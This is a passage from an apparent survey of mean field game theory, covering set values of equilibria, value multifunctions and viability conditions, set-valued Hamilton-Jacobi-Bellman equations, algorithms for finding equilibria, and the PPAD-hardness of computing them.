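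The bound on costs is $C_L\theta_N^{1/4}$, where the power $1/4$ comes from the method. A control may be arbitrarily steep in the player's own position, so two players who start together and face slightly different populations may soon be far apart. Iseri and Zhang therefore use Girsanov's theorem to compare the probabilities of the same path under the two populations. The mean square difference between these probabilities is of order $\theta_N^{1/2}$, and taking the square root gives the cost bound.

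In three dimensions or fewer, this gives an error of order $N^{-1/12}$, which for a million players is about $0.3$ times an unknown constant. The bound is enough to prove a limit theorem but doesn't give a useful error estimate for an actual game.

### Players who act differently

Requiring finitely many players to use a common control is a strong restriction. Without it, two players in the same state can choose different actions, and in the two-state example this produces new values. If 30 of 100 players choose $0.1$ and 70 choose $0.9$, the expected final share is $0.66$ and everyone's cost is $0.75$, apart from differences of order $1/N$. With $N$ players the possible values are $0.19+0.8j/N$ for $j=0,\dots,N$, and as $N$ grows they fill the interval from $0.19$ to $0.99$. If players may use relaxed controls, the set of values of the mean field game is exactly this interval.

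Iseri and Zhang show that this holds in general for the discrete model. Their heterogeneous equilibria give each player a separate control, which may depend on the player's past states and, with Lipschitz constant $L$, on the empirical measure. No player randomises. The players' possible savings must average at most $\varepsilon$, so at most a share $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of them can save $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or more. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, at most 1% of the players can save $0.01$ or more.

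Players in the same state no longer face exactly the same game, which complicates the definition of a value. In the two-state example, a player who chooses $0.1$ faces one more opponent choosing $0.9$ than a player who chooses $0.9$ does, and the first player's least achievable cost is higher by $0.8/N$. If a value function had to match every player's least cost as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the set for a fixed $N$ could be empty. Iseri and Zhang therefore require it to match the least cost of at least one player in each state. The limit is the same under either requirement.

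The two inclusions then hold as before, with the relaxed set value in the middle. The difficulty is that each player in a finite population has one deterministic control, while a relaxed control is a single rule by which every player randomises at each step.

To connect them, Iseri and Zhang describe a continuum of players by a distribution $\Lambda$ over pairs consisting of a starting state and a complete control. A finite population is already of this form, with weight $1/N$ on each player's pair. One can translate between $\Lambda$ and relaxed controls in both directions:

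- Given $\Lambda$, look at all players who share a history up to time $s$. The relaxed control takes action $a$ with probability equal to the share of them whose control prescribes $a$.
- Given a relaxed control, let each player draw an action for every possible time and history in advance, independently, and then follow this plan.

Both translations preserve the flow and the average cost of the players in each starting state, so the two kinds of approximate equilibria have the same set of values. The translations need not be inverses. For example, suppose actions do not affect transitions, and half the players always take one action while the other half always take another. Under the corresponding relaxed control, each player chooses between the two actions by a fresh coin toss at every step. If players draw their plans from that control, many of them switch actions, but the average costs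 are the same because costs add up over time.

To prove the left inclusion, one freezes the empirical measure in each player's control, reads off $\Lambda$ and translates it into a relaxed control. To prove the right inclusion, one starts from a relaxed control and assigns a deterministic plan to each of $N$ players. Iseri and Zhang do this by grouping the actions into finitely many small sets, which leaves finitely many plans, and then assigning players to plans in the right proportions, rounding to whole numbers of players.

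The rounding error is negligible only if there are many more players than plans. With two states, two actions and ten steps, a player has $1+2+\dots+2^9=1023$ possible histories at which to act, and so $2^{1023}$ plans. By the law of large numbers, far fewer players would be enough if they drew their plans at random, but the cruder rounding method is enough for a limit theorem.

Iseri and Zhang prove the heterogeneous result only in discrete time, and mention technical obstacles to convergence in the diffusion model. That case appears to be still open. Work since then has gone in neighbouring directions:

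- *Mean Field Game of Controls with State Reflections* (2025) proves convergence both ways between approximate $N$-player equilibria and weak mean field equilibria, for diffusions that reflect at a boundary, but it concerns equilibria and not sets of values.
- *Set Values of Dynamic Nonzero Sum Games and Set Valued Hamiltonians* (2024) studies set values for a fixed number of players.
- Averboukh and Mayorga do not consider finite games.

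The distinction may not matter in many diffusion models, because single actions can replace mixtures under a convexity condition like the one in Lacker's existence proof. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* uses the same step.

### Values or equilibria

Lacker's theorems on closed-loop equilibria left a gap between strong and weak equilibria, which Djete closed for games with common noise. In Iseri and Zhang's work, the finite-player set values converge to exactly the mean field set value they started from, so no such gap arises. Their limits involve only deterministic flows and need neither common noise nor an extra signal.

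Iseri and Zhang get this result by restricting the players more than Lacker, who lets them observe every other player's state and react to it abruptly. They argue that nobody in a large population can observe everyone individually, and that the Lipschitz condition is mild because the constant $L$ may differ from one equilibrium to another. In ordinary control problems, Lipschitz controls can usually approximate a discontinuous optimal control with almost no loss in value.

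They concede that games are different, and that some closed-loop equilibria have values that are not close to those of any Lipschitz approximate equilibrium. The agreement among the 10,000 players is an example for homogeneous equilibria. Its value of $0.79$ is in the relaxed set, but relaxed controls cannot always make up for the restriction. In the earlier game where the players move together from time 1 in a random direction, a player starting at 0 has an expected cost of $-1$. Under deterministic flows, that player's expected cost can only be $-4$ or $0$, with or without relaxed controls.

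Iseri and Zhang defend their approach by arguing that such equilibria have little practical use. Players always observe the population with some error, and a control that jumps is sensitive to small errors. Machine learning methods also produce controls that are at least locally Lipschitz, so they essentially cannot reach these values.

The argument about errors is convincing if every player estimates the population separately. Among 10,000 players, the share in the lower state typically varies by about $0.005$, so players whose estimates are off by $0.02$ could not agree on which side of the threshold the share is. But if they all read the same published figure, a wrong figure coordinates them as well as a right one. The argument about algorithms is also weaker for moderate $N$. With 100 players, the agreed control needs a slope of only 80 in the share, which a neural network can represent.

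Iseri and Zhang expect that the limiting set would be strictly larger than the relaxed set value if players could react to every player's state. They leave open which mean field equilibria would produce this larger set. Djete's theorem suggests that weak equilibria would, at least for games with common noise.

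## Recognising equilibrium values by time consistency

Iseri and Zhang start from the set of all equilibrium values and prove that it satisfies a dynamic programming principle. The opposite problem is to start from a proposed set of functions for each time and distribution, obtained from a formula, a guess or a computer program, and decide whether these functions are equilibrium values. Checking this directly is laborious because, for each function, one has to find a flow of measures up to time $T$, and the flow depends on the later values, which in turn depend on the flow. Averboukh and Mayorga show that it is enough to check whether the proposed sets fit together over short periods, provided they satisfy the terminal condition and contain their own limits.

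### Value multifunctions

Averboukh (2018), in *Viability analysis of the first-order mean field games*, defined value multifunctions for games without noise. A value multifunction $\mathcal W$ assigns to each time $t$ and distribution $m$ a set $\mathcal W(t,m)$ of functions of a player's position. At time $T$ the set contains only the terminal cost $G(\cdot,m)$. At earlier times, every function in the set must be the value function of some mean field equilibrium that starts from $m$ at time $t$. Averboukh (2021), in *Control theory approach to continuous-time finite state mean field games*, did the same for games with finitely many states, and Averboukh and Mayorga treated players with individual noise in November 2026. All three papers maximise payoffs, which are converted to costs here.

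A value multifunction may leave out equilibrium values, and its sets may be empty before time $T$. The largest value multifunction, $\mathcal V^{\max}$, contains all equilibrium values and corresponds to the raw set value.

In the target game, the target $y$ determines a player's value function, so a candidate map assigns a set of targets to each time $t$ and population mean $a$. With $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$ and $T=1$, $\mathcal V^{\max}$ assigns the set of targets $\{0,\pm1.915\}$ to time 0 and mean 0. A map that keeps only the equilibrium with the lowest average cost is also a value multifunction.

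### Viability

Suppose a point $z$ moves according to the ordinary differential equation $\dot z=f(z)$, where $f$ is continuous, and let $K$ be a closed set. The set is viable if from each of its points there is at least one solution that never leaves it. Nagumo's theorem of 1942 gives a test that does not require solving the equation. The set is viable, at least until a solution runs off to infinity, exactly when

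$$\liminf_{\delta\to0^+}\frac{\mathrm{dist}\big(z+\delta f(z),K\big)}{\delta}=0\qquad\text{for every }z\in K.$$

A short step in the direction of motion may leave $K$, but only by a distance that is small compared with the step. For example, let $K$ be the unit circle and let $f$ be tangent to it with length 1. A straight step of length $\delta$ from a point on the circle ends at distance $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}-1\approx\delta^2/2$ from the circle, which is small compared with $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

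The target game fits this framework. A candidate map is a set $K$ of triples $(t,a,y)$, and because the target stays the same while the mean moves, each triple moves with velocity

$$\Big(1,\ \frac{y-a}{1+T-t},\ 0\Big).$$

If $K$ contains exactly one target $Y(t,a)$ for each time and mean, and $Y$ is smooth, then Nagumo's condition is the master equation of the target game.

The condition still makes sense when there are several targets. For $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, the equilibrium triples form a folded surface, with one point for each final mean $M$ and time $t$. The surface is smooth and the motion is tangent to it everywhere, even at the folds, where $\partial_aY$ is infinite and the master equation breaks down.

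### Moving a value and a distribution forward

In a general game, the object that evolves over time is a pair of a value function and a distribution. Averboukh and Mayorga consider players on a torus, a space that wraps around in every direction. Each player is subject to its own noise, and its steering cost is strictly convex and grows faster than linearly with speed. The costs $F$ and $G$ are Lipschitz in position and distribution, and $G$ is twice differentiable in position.

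For times $s<r$, the forward operator $\Phi^{r,s}$ takes a function $\varphi$ and a distribution $\mu$ at time $s$ and returns a set of pairs $(\psi,\nu)$ at time $r$. A pair belongs to the set if the game on $[s,r]$ with terminal cost $\psi$ has an equilibrium

- whose flow starts at $\mu$ and ends at $\nu$, and
- whose value function at time $s$ is $\varphi$.

There may be several such pairs or none. In the example on a circle, there is exactly one for each equilibrium value. Going back in time by $r-s$ multiplies the $k$-th Fourier coefficient of a transformed value function by $e^{-4\pi^2k^2(r-s)}$. This factor is never zero, so the earlier function determines the later one. Going forward multiplies the coefficient by the inverse of this factor, which for $r-s=0.1$ is about 52 for $k=1$ and about 7 million for $k=2$. If the coefficients of a proposed function do not shrink quickly enough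 as $k$ grows, no later function leads back to it, and the operator returns the empty set.

The operators compose. Moving from $s$ to $r$ and then from $r$ to $\theta$ reaches the same pairs as moving from $s$ to $\theta$ directly:

$$\Phi^{\theta,s}=\Phi^{\theta,r}\circ\Phi^{r,s}.$$

The proof cuts and pastes equilibria, as in the proof of the principle for the raw set value. Cutting an equilibrium at time $r$ splits the population's average loss from suboptimal play into a loss before $r$ and a loss after it. Both are non-negative and they add up to zero, so both are zero. The proof does not need players to reach every position with positive probability, because $\psi$ is by definition the least cost from every point, including points where there are no players.

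### The sufficiency theorem

A map $\mathcal W$ is closed if it contains its own limits. More precisely, if $t_n\to t$, $m_n\to m$, $\psi_n\in\mathcal W(t_n,m_n)$ and $\psi_n\to\psi$ uniformly, then $\psi\in\mathcal W(t,m)$. Averboukh and Mayorga prove that a closed map with $\mathcal W(T,m)=\{G(\cdot,m)\}$ is a value multifunction if it satisfies the following dynamic programming principle for some $\delta>0$. For all times $s<r<T$ with $r-s<\delta$, every distribution $\mu$ and every $\varphi\in\mathcal W(s,\mu)$, there is a pair

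$$(\psi,\nu)\in\Phi^{r,s}(\varphi,\mu)\quad\text{with}\quad\psi\in\mathcal W(r,\nu).$$

This is a viability condition. Now $K$ is the set of all triples $(t,m,\varphi)$ with $\varphi\in\mathcal W(t,m)$, and the forward operators replace the differential equation. One still has to find equilibria on short intervals, but with terminal costs from the candidate map instead of $G$.

To prove the theorem, fix $\varphi\in\mathcal W(s,\mu)$.

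1. Because the operators compose, short steps can be joined into a step from $s$ to any later time before $T$.
2. Choose times $r_n$ that increase to $T$. For each $n$, there is an equilibrium on $[s,r_n]$ whose flow starts at $\mu$ and ends at some $\nu_n$. Its terminal cost $\psi_n$ belongs to $\mathcal W(r_n,\nu_n)$, and its value function at time $s$ is $\varphi$.
3. All the players' speeds satisfy a common bound, and all the $\psi_n$ share a bound and a Lipschitz constant. A subsequence of the relaxed controls, the flows and the $\psi_n$ therefore converges. Let $\nu$ and $\psi$ be the limits of $\nu_n$ and $\psi_n$.
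4. Since $\mathcal W$ is closed, $\psi\in\mathcal W(T,\nu)$, so $\psi=G(\cdot,\nu)$.
5. In each equilibrium, the population's average cost equals the average of the least costs. Both sides converge, so the limiting flow is an equilibrium of the whole game, and $\varphi$ is its value function.

The principle involves only times before $T$, so the terminal cost enters through step 4 alone. The theorem would be false without closedness. In the target game, suppose a candidate map contains only the target 5 at every time before $T$ and the correct cost at $T$. Players who steer towards 5 keep doing so, and the map therefore satisfies the principle. But with $T=1$ and a starting mean of 0, they finish at a mean of 2.5, where the actual target is about 2. The map is not closed, because the value functions converge to $(x-5)^2/2$ as $t\to T$, which is not the terminal cost. Averboukh's 2018 paper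 lets $r$ equal $T$ in the viability condition, which imposes the terminal cost directly.

### What the principle accepts and rejects

The largest value multifunction, $\mathcal V^{\max}$, passes the test because it is closed and the rest of any equilibrium, from any later time, is also an equilibrium. Every map that passes the test is a value multifunction, so $\mathcal V^{\max}$ is the largest closed map with the right terminal condition that satisfies the principle.

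Smaller maps can also pass the test. One example in the target game is the map given by the equilibria that large finite games select. Each nonzero mean has one target, with the same sign as the mean. At mean 0, there are two opposite targets if more than $1/3$ unit of time remains, and otherwise the target is 0. The map is consistent over time because the population never crosses 0 in these equilibria, and it is closed because it contains both targets at the jump.

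The map that keeps only the equilibrium with the lowest average cost fails the time-consistency principle, although all its values are equilibrium values. With $T=1$ and a starting mean of $0.2$, this equilibrium has a target of about $-0.41$. By time $0.66$, the population's mean has fallen to about $0.0001$. From there, the lowest-cost equilibrium has a target of about $-0.02$ and an average cost of $0.0002$, compared with $0.061$ for continuing towards $-0.41$. (Both costs omit the part due to noise and the spread of positions.) The map no longer contains the value the players have been expecting. The principle is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a map's values to be equilibrium values.

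### One small step at a time

For games without noise, Averboukh replaced the short intervals with a condition on infinitely short ones, as in Nagumo's theorem. A player at $x$ chooses a control from a compact set. The control determines the player's velocity $v$ and running cost $c$, which may also depend on the time, the position and the population.

Take a function $\varphi\in\mathcal W(t,m)$ and assign velocities and running costs to the players, where players at the same place may receive different ones. Now let everyone move in a straight line for a short time $\delta$, and let $m_\delta$ be the resulting distribution. The condition requires a function $\varphi_\delta\in\mathcal W(t+\delta,m_\delta)$ such that

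$$\varphi(x)=\min_{(v,c)}\big\{\varphi_\delta(x+\delta v)+\delta c\big\}+o(\delta)$$

uniformly in $x$, where the minimum runs over the available velocities and costs and their mixtures. The average of $\varphi_\delta(x+\delta v)+\delta c$ over the population, with the assigned $v$ and $c$, must also be at most the average of $\varphi$ plus $o(\delta)$. Thus $\varphi$ is the least cost for a player who looks one step ahead, and the assigned velocities achieve it on average. Such steps must exist for a sequence of $\delta$ that tends to 0. The assigned velocities and costs may differ slightly from the available ones, provided that the error vanishes in the limit.

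Averboukh calls the set of limiting assignments the set-valued derivative of $\mathcal W$. Suppose that $\mathcal W$ is closed, that its sets are never empty and that all its functions share a bound and a Lipschitz constant. Then $\mathcal W$ is viable if and only if the derivative is non-empty at every point before time $T$, with a common bound on the assigned speeds and costs. A viable $\mathcal W$ with the right terminal condition is a value multifunction. The check involves no equilibrium problem, because the population's distribution and the available velocities stay fixed during each step.

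No such condition is known yet for games with individual noise, and Averboukh and Mayorga describe it as work in progress. One difficulty is probably that noise moves a player by a distance of order $\sqrt\delta$ in time $\delta$, much further than $\delta v$. The effect of a step then depends on the second derivatives of $\varphi_\delta$, which uniform convergence does not control.

### Finite states and backward runs

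If players move among $d$ states, a value function is a list of $d$ numbers, and the equations for the values and the population are ordinary differential equations. Averboukh turns the search for equilibria into a single control problem. Let everyone use the relaxed control $\alpha$, let $m$ be the resulting flow, and let $\varphi_i(t)$ be the least cost from state $i$ against this flow. Add a fictitious player who also uses $\alpha$ and whose starting distribution $\mu(t_0)$ gives every state positive weight. The expected amount that this player loses by using $\alpha$ and not an optimal control is

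$$\sum_i\mu_i(T)\,G_i(m(T))+\int_{t_0}^T\sum_i\mu_i(t)\,F_i(t,m(t),\alpha_i(t))\,dt-\sum_i\mu_i(t_0)\,\varphi_i(t_0).$$

The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\alpha$ is optimal from every state. An equilibrium exists, so the minimum loss is zero and the equilibria are exactly the controls that minimise it. The fictitious player is needed only if some states are empty at the start, because a control could otherwise prescribe a bad action in an empty state without making the population worse off. Iseri and Zhang avoid this difficulty by starting from distributions that give every state positive weight.

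The formulation also describes all equilibrium values. A run starts from any final distributions for the population and the fictitious player, with $\varphi(T)=G(m(T))$, and solves the equations backward under any relaxed control, tracking the accumulated loss. The set $\mathcal V^{\max}(t_0,m_0)$ consists of exactly the vectors $\varphi(t_0)$ from runs that reach $m_0$ with zero loss and with the fictitious player equally likely to be in each state, though any other positive weights would also work. The accumulated loss never falls as time moves forward, so if it is zero at both ends, it is zero throughout.

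Running backward removes the circularity because all the conditions apply at time $T$. In the two-state game of Cecchin and colleagues, one only has to choose the final difference $M$ between the shares, and the equation given earlier yields the starting difference. With $T=1$, the final differences $0.68$, $-0.12$ and $-0.54$ all lead back to a starting difference of about $0.1$. They correspond to the three equilibria of a population that starts with 55% of its players in state 1. The drawback is that one has to try all final distributions, including those that lead back to starting points of no interest.

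Averboukh also gives a viability test for finite states and derives a version of the master equation that allows a set of population velocities, because several controls can be optimal at once. Any smooth solution with the right terminal condition gives a value multifunction with one value at each time and distribution.

### Two lines of work

Iseri and Zhang wrote in July 2021 that, to their knowledge, their paper was the first to study the dynamic value of mean field games without assuming a unique equilibrium. Averboukh and Mayorga also call them the first to study the dynamics of the set of equilibrium values, but credit Averboukh with introducing the value multifunction. But Averboukh's preprint of May 2018 already contained the value multifunction, the composition of the forward operators and the sufficiency theorem for games without noise. It also stated, without proof, that the largest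 value multifunction is viable. His paper on finite states followed in March 2021. Iseri and Zhang's paper was the first to contain the dynamic programming principle for approximate equilibria and the convergence of finite-player set values.

Iseri and Zhang prove that the set value satisfies a dynamic programming principle. This does not imply that every set with the same property consists of equilibrium values, and the map with the constant target 5 shows that a condition at time $T$ is also needed. Averboukh and Mayorga give conditions under which any proposed map contains only equilibrium values, though it may omit some.

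Another difference is that Averboukh and Mayorga use exact equilibria, while Iseri and Zhang need approximate ones for their convergence theorem. In Averboukh and Mayorga's games, strictly convex steering costs and individual noise make the optimal control unique, so limits of equilibrium values are again equilibrium values and exact equilibria are enough. The compactness argument in the proof suggests that approximate equilibria would add no new values in these games as long as speeds are bounded. A value multifunction also records each value function on the whole torus, including positions without players, which the continuous-time set value ignores.

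Only Iseri and Zhang treat games with finitely many players, but their convergence theorem can also apply to functions that pass the other paper's test. In a game that satisfies the assumptions of both papers, each such function belongs to the set value, because every exact equilibrium is also an approximate one. The theorem then implies that the function is an approximate equilibrium value of every finite game with sufficiently many players.

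## Equations and algorithms for finding all equilibria or all values

Averboukh and Mayorga's theorem gives a test for a proposed set of values but doesn't provide the set. In an ordinary control problem, the dynamic programming principle leads to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which a computer can solve backward from the terminal cost. The set value also satisfies a dynamic programming principle, so one can look for an equation whose unknown is a set.

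### An equation for a moving set

*Set-valued Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (Iseri and Zhang, 2023) derives such an equation for a problem with one controller and $m$ costs. Let $\mathbb V(t,x)$ be the set of all lists of $m$ expected costs that the controller can achieve from state $x$ at time $t$. The equation describes how the boundary of this set moves in time.

Suppose there are two costs and no state, and at each moment the controller picks a point $a$ in the unit disc and pays its two coordinates as costs per unit of time. With $T-t$ units of time left, the achievable totals form a disc of radius $T-t$, whose boundary moves inward at speed 1. If $\mathbf n$ is the outward unit normal at a boundary point, then $\mathbf n\cdot\partial_t\mathbb V=-1$ and the largest value of $\mathbf n\cdot a$ is 1, so the two add up to zero. The general equation has the same form:

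$$\sup_{a,\zeta}\ \mathbf n\cdot\big[\partial_t\mathbb V+h(t,x,y,\partial_x\mathbb V,\partial_{xx}\mathbb V,a,\zeta)\big]=0\qquad\text{at every boundary point }y.$$

The variable $\zeta$ appears when the state is noisy. The noise may also make a point slide along the boundary, and if the boundary is curved, random sliding moves the point off the set. On a circle of radius $r$, sideways noise of strength $\zeta$ pushes the point outward at an average speed of $\zeta^2/(2r)$, and $h$ contains a correction for this. With a single cost, the set is an interval, so a boundary point cannot slide, and the equation splits into two ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, one for the lowest achievable cost and one for the highest.

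Iseri and Zhang prove that the set value of the control problem is the only classical solution, provided that it has an interior and a smooth boundary. Sets of equilibrium values often have neither. The target game has three isolated value functions. In the two-state example with relaxed controls, the value can be any number from $0.19$ to $0.99$ but is the same in both states, so the set is a line segment in the plane. Such sets would require weaker notions of solution, which Iseri and Zhang leave to later work.

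For games with finitely many players, Feinstein and colleagues treat a candidate list of the players' costs as an extra variable in a standard Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The set value consists of the lists for which the solution is zero.

### The set-valued Hamiltonian

Qiao and Zhang (2024) also study finitely many players, in *Set Values of Dynamic Nonzero Sum Games and Set Valued Hamiltonians*. Their players maximise payoffs, which are converted to costs here. All $N$ players steer a common state,

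$$dX=b(t,X,\alpha)\,dt+dB,$$

where $\alpha$ lists their controls, which may depend on the past path of $X$. Player $i$ pays a running cost $f_i(t,X,\alpha)$ and a terminal cost $g_i(X_T)$. Suppose that the player's future cost has slope $z^i$ in the state. Over the next instant, the player then wants to minimise

$$h_i(t,x,z^i,a)=z^i\cdot b(t,x,a)+f_i(t,x,a).$$

For fixed $t$, $x$ and $z=(z^1,\dots,z^N)$, the players face a game in which each chooses once. The set-valued Hamiltonian $\mathbb H(t,x,z)$ is the set value of this game, so it contains every list of the players' costs that $\varepsilon$-equilibria can approximate for every $\varepsilon>0$.

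The main theorem builds the set value of the whole game from these small ones. At each time, select an element $\eta_t$ of $\mathbb H(t,X_t,Z_t)$, where $Z_t$ contains the slopes of the remaining costs $Y_t$:

$$Y^i_t=g_i(X_T)+\int_t^T\eta^i_r\,dr-\int_t^TZ^i_r\cdot dB_r.$$

Here $X$ is pure noise, because $h_i$ already includes the effect of the drift. Suppose that $b$, $f$ and $g$ are bounded and uniformly continuous, and that $\mathbb H$ is non-empty, continuous and the closure of a list of functions $H^1,H^2,\dots$ with a common Lipschitz constant in $z$. The set value is then the closure of the set of starting values $Y_0$ obtained by choosing which $H^n$ to apply at each time, based on the path so far. This turns the game into a control problem whose control is the choice of equilibrium. If $\mathbb H$ is only continuous, the theorem uses selections that come arbitrarily close to $\mathbb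 H$ on average.

For example, suppose the two drivers on a narrow road meet continuously from time 0 to $T$, pay their earlier losses of 0, 1 or 5 per unit of time, and each choose a probability of swerving right. The one-shot game has three equilibria, with a cost of $0$, $1$ or $25/9$ to each driver, so

$$\mathbb H=\{(0,0),\,(1,1),\,(25/9,25/9)\}.$$

The set value at time 0 contains every pair $(c,c)$ with $0\le c\le25T/9$. For example, swerving right for half the time and left for the other half gives $c=T/2$.

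If $\mathbb H$ always has exactly one element, and that element is Lipschitz in $z$, the game has one value. This value solves a system of $N$ equations of the same kind as the Nash system in the first section.

The Hamiltonian can also be empty. Suppose each of two players chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 pays player 2 at rate 1 whenever the choices match. One player always gains by switching, so $\mathbb H$ and the set value are both empty. More generally, Qiao and Zhang note that a two-player zero-sum game has no value if it matters who commits to an action first. In the matching game, player 1 pays at rate 1 if he commits first and nothing if he commits second. If the players may choose probabilities instead, the order no longer matters, $\mathbb H=\{(1/2,-1/2)\}$, and the value is $(T/2,-T/2)$.

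The continuity of $\mathbb H$ is restrictive, because a small change in the slopes can eliminate an equilibrium of the one-shot game, as the small extra cost did in the two-state example. It is also an open question whether selections that depend only on the current state would give the same set.

Iseri and Zhang left set-valued equations for mean field games to future research, and the problem appears to be still open. Qiao and Zhang mention a working paper by Iseri and Zhang on set-valued equations for nonzero-sum games. For mean field games without noise, Averboukh's one-step condition is the closest result to an equation. With individual noise, even that condition is unfinished.

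### What iteration finds

Without an equation for the whole set, one can search for individual equilibria. The usual algorithms alternate between solving the player's problem against a fixed flow and recomputing the flow from the solution. Each run finds at most one equilibrium. In the target game with $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, repeated best responses reach the middle equilibrium only if they start exactly there, and with $h(m)=-4\tanh(m)$ they end up alternating between two means.

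In fictitious play, the players respond to the average of all earlier flows. This removes the second problem, since the averages then converge to the equilibrium at 0. But with $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$ they still move away from the middle equilibrium, and in other games they can cycle. In Bressan and Nguyen's game in the plane, the best response to a mean at distance $r$ from the origin lies at distance $2r/(1+r^2)$, rotated by a fixed angle. If the angle is 45 degrees, the origin is the only equilibrium, but the averages approach a circle of radius about $0.64$ around it and keep circling forever. Each circuit takes about 535 times as many rounds as all the rounds before it.

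In games that satisfy the submodularity condition, monotone iteration from the lowest and the highest flow finds the two extreme equilibria. Each step also gives bounds between which all the other equilibria must lie.

### Equilibria as the zeros of a function

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *MF-OMO*, replace the alternation with a single minimisation problem. Their games have $S$ states, $A$ actions and times $0,\dots,T$. The main unknown, $L_t(s,a)$, is the share of players who are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at time $t$. There are two auxiliary unknowns. The vector $y$ stands for the least cost from each state and time, and $z_t(s,a)$ stands for the extra cost of taking action $a$ instead of the best one. Both $L$ and $z$ must be non-negative. The function to minimise adds up

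- the squared errors in the equations that move the population from one time to the next,
- the squared errors in the dynamic programming equations that link $y$ and $z$ to the costs, and
- the sum of all the products $z_t(s,a)L_t(s,a)$.

No term can be negative. If the first two are zero, the third is what the population loses by taking suboptimal actions. The sum is therefore zero exactly when $L$ is an equilibrium.

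The one-shot game of drivers on a narrow road has one state and one time. If a share $p$ swerves right and $y$ and $z$ have their correct values, only the third term remains:

$$\ell(p)=\begin{cases}p\,(4-9p)&p\le4/9,\\(1-p)(9p-4)&p\ge4/9.\end{cases}$$

It is zero at the three equilibria, $0$, $4/9$ and $1$, and peaks at $2/9$ and $13/18$. Moving downhill from any $p$ between the peaks leads to $4/9$. Repeated best responses lead to $0$ or $1$ unless they start exactly at $4/9$.

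Projected gradient descent takes a step downhill and then returns to the nearest admissible point. Guo and colleagues prove that it converges to any isolated equilibrium from all starting points close enough to it, provided the costs and transition probabilities are smooth and satisfy a mild condition that excludes endless oscillation. If there are finitely many equilibria, the method can therefore find all of them from suitable starting points. The theorem requires neither contraction nor monotonicity, but it does not specify how close the starting point must be, so repeatedly finding the same three equilibria does not rule out a fourth. A run can also stop at a local minimum that isn't an equilibrium, but this is easy to detect because the function being minimized is not zero there.

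Guo and colleagues also show that if the function is at most $\varepsilon^2$, a player's average gain from deviating is at most $C\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$. With two states, two actions, $T=10$, costs between $-1$ and $1$ with Lipschitz constant 1, and transitions that do not depend on the population, their formula gives $C\approx10{,}000$. To guarantee a gain of at most $0.01$, the function must then be reduced to about $10^{-12}$. If transitions depend on the population, $C$ grows exponentially with $T$.

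### Complete lists

Some games, such as those with costs linear in $L$ and transitions that do not depend on the population, allow a search that is certain to find every equilibrium. At an equilibrium of such a game, $L_t(s,a)$ or $z_t(s,a)$ is zero for every time, state and action. Once we choose which of the two is zero in each case, the remaining conditions are linear, and a linear program can check whether they have a solution. Guo and colleagues show that finitely many linear programs suffice for these games. However, the number of combinations to check can be huge, reaching $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion, with just two states, two actions and $T=10$.

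The other easy case is a game that reduces to one equation for one number, as the target game does. With $T=1$ and $m_0=0$, the equilibrium means are the zeros of $g(m)=m-\tanh(2m)$ between $-1$ and $1$. The slope of $g$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $g$ has no zero within $0.005$ of any point where $|g|$ exceeds $0.005$. Evaluating $g$ at the 201 multiples of $0.01$ from $-1$ to $1$ therefore rules out zeros everywhere except in three short intervals, around $-0.96$, $0$ and $0.96$. On each interval $g$ is strictly monotone and changes sign, so it has exactly one zero there, and the game has exactly three equilibria.

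The same method works for Averboukh and Mayorga's game on a circle, where one scalar equation gives all the solutions from any starting distribution. The method quickly becomes impractical when players react to more than one number. With five numbers, using the same grid for each would require about $3\times10^{11}$ points.

### How hard the problem is

Computational complexity theory explains why no fast general method is known. The relevant notion is PPAD-completeness rather than NP-completeness, because NP-completeness concerns yes-or-no questions and an equilibrium always exists here. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems in which a combinatorial principle guarantees a solution: if each point in a finite network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere.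 Finding the end may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all the others, including the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three classes of games with finitely many states and actions:

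- stationary games, in which the population's distribution stays constant, with Lipschitz costs and transitions,
- games with a finite horizon and Lipschitz costs, even if transitions do not depend on the population, and
- the same finite-horizon games with linear costs.

The last class is the one whose games can be solved with finitely many linear programs, so no method can solve all these games in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. But if the costs are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population, continuous-time versions of fictitious play get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in a time of order $1/\varepsilon$.

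These theorems concern finding a single equilibrium. A complete list can be too long to write down even when each equilibrium is easy to find. Suppose that the drivers live in 20 towns of equal size and only meet others from their own town. Each town can be in any of its three equilibria, whatever the others do, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, equilibria. The cost in a town is $0$, $1$ or $25/9$ depending on its equilibrium, so all $3^{20}$ equilibria have different value functions. The set of values can be described briefly, one town at a time, but an algorithm that lists the values one by one would not find this description.

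Yardim and colleagues also show that a mean field equilibrium may poorly approximate an equilibrium of the finite game. When transitions depend on the population, small deviations from the mean field flow can grow at every step. In the worst case, players can gain an amount proportional to the horizon $H$ by deviating from the mean field equilibrium, unless the number of players $N$ is at least of order $2^H$. For stationary games with discount factor $\gamma$, the worst-case gain shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, halving this bound takes about 96 times as many players. If one step of the population's motion brings any two distributions closer together by a fixed factor, the gain shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, with a constant that grows only polynomially in $H$.
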